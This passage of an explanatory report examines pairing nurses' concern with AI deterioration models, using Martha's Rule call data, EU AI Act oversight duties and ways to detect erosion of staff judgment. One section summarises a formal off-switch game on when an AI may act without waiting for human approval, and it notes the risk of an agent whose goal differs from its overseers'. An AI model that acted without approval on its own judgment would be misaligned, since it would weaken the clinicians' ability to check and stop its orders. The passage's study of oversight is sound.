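Letting either the nurse or the model raise the alarm finds 21 more patients than relying on only one of them, but it doubles the false alarms. If the two flagged more of the same patients, both increases would be smaller. Requiring them to agree nearly eliminates false alarms but misses half the patients, so a low score from the model should never cancel a nurse's call.

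Both parts of this arrangement already exist. Many hospitals let worried nurses call the rapid response team, and the New Jersey hospitals added automatic calls.

### Martha's Rule

In England, patients and families can call for help too. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13, after her family repeatedly raised concerns. Under Martha's Rule, staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Patients, relatives and staff can also ask a different team for an urgent review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls from September 2024 to July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July.

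A detailed breakdown in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) covers the first 13,481 calls.

| Caller | Calls | Acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Calls from staff were twice as likely to be right about deterioration as calls from families, but families' calls identified more than twice as many cases. A hospital that accepted calls only from staff would have missed most of the cases that the calls identified.

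From June 2025, hospitals also reported whether an early warning score would have prompted a review anyway. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration, and in 1,816 of them (81%) the score was too low to trigger a review. Of those 1,816 calls, 254 led to a transfer of care and 994 to another change in treatment. NHS England takes this as a sign that the calls identify patients the score would have missed.

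That is probably right, and these are some of the largest figures on concern raised before a score is high. But a high score brings a review by itself, so families have less reason to call, and the calls are disproportionately about patients with low scores. The figures therefore do not mean that scores miss four-fifths of deteriorating patients. Some of the 1,816 would have reached the threshold a few hours later, or a ward doctor would have noticed them. The score is also based on vital signs, and a model that reads the notes might have flagged more of these patients. NHS England publishes the figures as management information and advises caution in interpreting them.

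The daily question also seems useful. Of the calls about deterioration in which hospitals reported that staff had asked it, 448 were made because of the question, and 80% of those 448 led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Like the question to parents in Melbourne, it reaches people who would not have phoned.

### The cost in false alarms

About two-thirds of the calls up to March 2026 (9,145) did not concern acute deterioration, so there were roughly two false alarms for every true one. By a stricter standard, only one in five calls (2,504) led to a transfer or a change in treatment for a deteriorating patient.

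Many of the other calls were useful. Of the 9,145 calls, 3,340 raised a different clinical concern, such as a delayed test or a problem with medication, and 3,360 were about communication. The number of calls is also small. In March 2026, 216 hospital sites reported 1,180 calls, or five or six per site, while English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month. The number may grow as more wards and families learn about the scheme.

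The NHS is now extending Martha's Rule. In June, the Department of Health and Social Care announced one expansion in *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026), and emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028. Healthcare Today reports that in a pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts, people made 69 calls over about six months, and the trusts needed no extra clinical staff.

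An anonymous critical care nurse is more concerned in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026). The nurse's hospital had run a similar service for six years, typically receiving five to ten calls a month. Publicity for the national scheme has brought more calls about complaints and waiting times, and the nurse wants clearer expectations and separate routes for these calls. This is one person's account, but the national figures also include 1,014 non-clinical concerns. If critical care nurses are busy with calls about parking and waiting times, a caller with a deteriorating child may wait longer.

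Nobody yet knows how many lives the scheme has saved, because the call figures have no comparison group. *Martha's Rule in Action* (2026), an interim evaluation by the NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes, combines a case study of three trusts with a public survey and a review of earlier evidence. A three-year national study began in July.

### Calls for a visit and orders for treatment

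A rule that neither side can cancel the other's alarm suits requests to look at a patient, because an unnecessary visit does little harm, but it would be dangerous for treatment. If a nurse and an AI agent could each order insulin and neither could stop the other's order, the patient who had no lunch would still get his dose. For treatments that can injure, either side should be able to hold the dose until someone has checked. The check has to be quick, because an hour's delay in giving antibiotics can matter in sepsis.

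A formal result supports treating minor and serious mistakes differently. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a person and an AI that share a goal but have different information. The AI can act, wait for the person's approval or shut itself off. If the person has all the AI's information, the AI loses nothing by always waiting, and if the AI has all the person's information, it never needs to wait. When each has private information, the best joint plan can have the AI act without approval, even though the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, the AI runs code whose failure would be harmless but waits for approval to run code that could crash the computer, which gives better results on average than always waiting. The paper also proves that giving the person more information, or the AI less, can reduce how often the AI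 waits under the best plan. The proofs assume that waiting carries no penalty and that the person and the AI have exactly the same goal. The second assumption is a strong one for an agent instructed to shorten hospital stays.

### What oversight law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must supply such a system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December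 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

These requirements all concern the overseer's relation to the system, so an overseer could meet them without seeing the patient or knowing anything the model does not. The resident in the insulin example could have met every one and still approved the dose, because nobody mentioned the tray.

It would help somewhat to read "limitations" broadly enough that developers had to list what a model does not receive, because overseers would then know what to ask about. If the list included meal delivery, the resident might telephone the nurse. But the list would be useful only to overseers with the time and means to find out what is missing, and hospitals would have to provide both.

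### Safeguards against erosion

Any of these arrangements can get worse without anyone noticing. One safeguard is to record staff's judgment before showing them the AI's output. This gives researchers an opinion that the AI has not influenced, which they need to know what staff add. It also gives staff regular practice, and some evidence suggests that making people think first reduces overreliance on the AI. But clinicians who commit to an answer first may be slow to give it up when the AI is right.

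On a ward where the screen always shows a colored flag, nurses will soon see the AI's output. They could still rate a few patients at the start of each shift, after seeing them but before opening the patient list. The Mayo researchers collected 93% of their paper forms, which suggests the request is feasible, although nurses may start ticking "not worried" without thinking once the form becomes routine.

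The other safeguard is to test every year whether staff still add information. Following the principle behind ExpertTest, the hospital compares patients whom the model cannot tell apart and checks whether those who worried the nurses did worse. Suppose the model gave a risk of 1% on 10,000 patient-days, and 100 of them ended in deterioration. Nurses had worried about 20 of those 100 and about 5% of the others, so worry had an added ratio of 4 (20% divided by 5%). If two years later they worry about only 10 of every 100 that end in deterioration, and still about 5% of the others, the ratio has fallen to 2.

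Even with 10,000 patient-days, about a year in a 30-bed ward, a fall from 4 to 2 could be due to chance. Hospitals would need to pool results across wards, or with each other, to detect erosion before it had gone far.

The ratio can also fall either because the model has gained inputs or because staff are noticing less, and these causes call for opposite responses. A hospital can tell them apart by measuring how much nurses' worry adds to the predictions of an old, fixed score such as NEWS, as well as to those of its current model. If worry adds as much to NEWS as it used to but less to the current model, the model probably now captures more of what nurses notice. If worry adds less to both, nurses are probably spending less time with patients or judging their condition less well.

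Both comparisons need an outcome that the nurse's worry does not cause, and there will usually be too few deaths to use. Reviewers who do not know the nurse's rating could instead read a sample of cases, as they did at the Mayo Clinic. They should also read cases in which the nurse was not worried, because a nurse who has stopped noticing problems will mostly record no worry.
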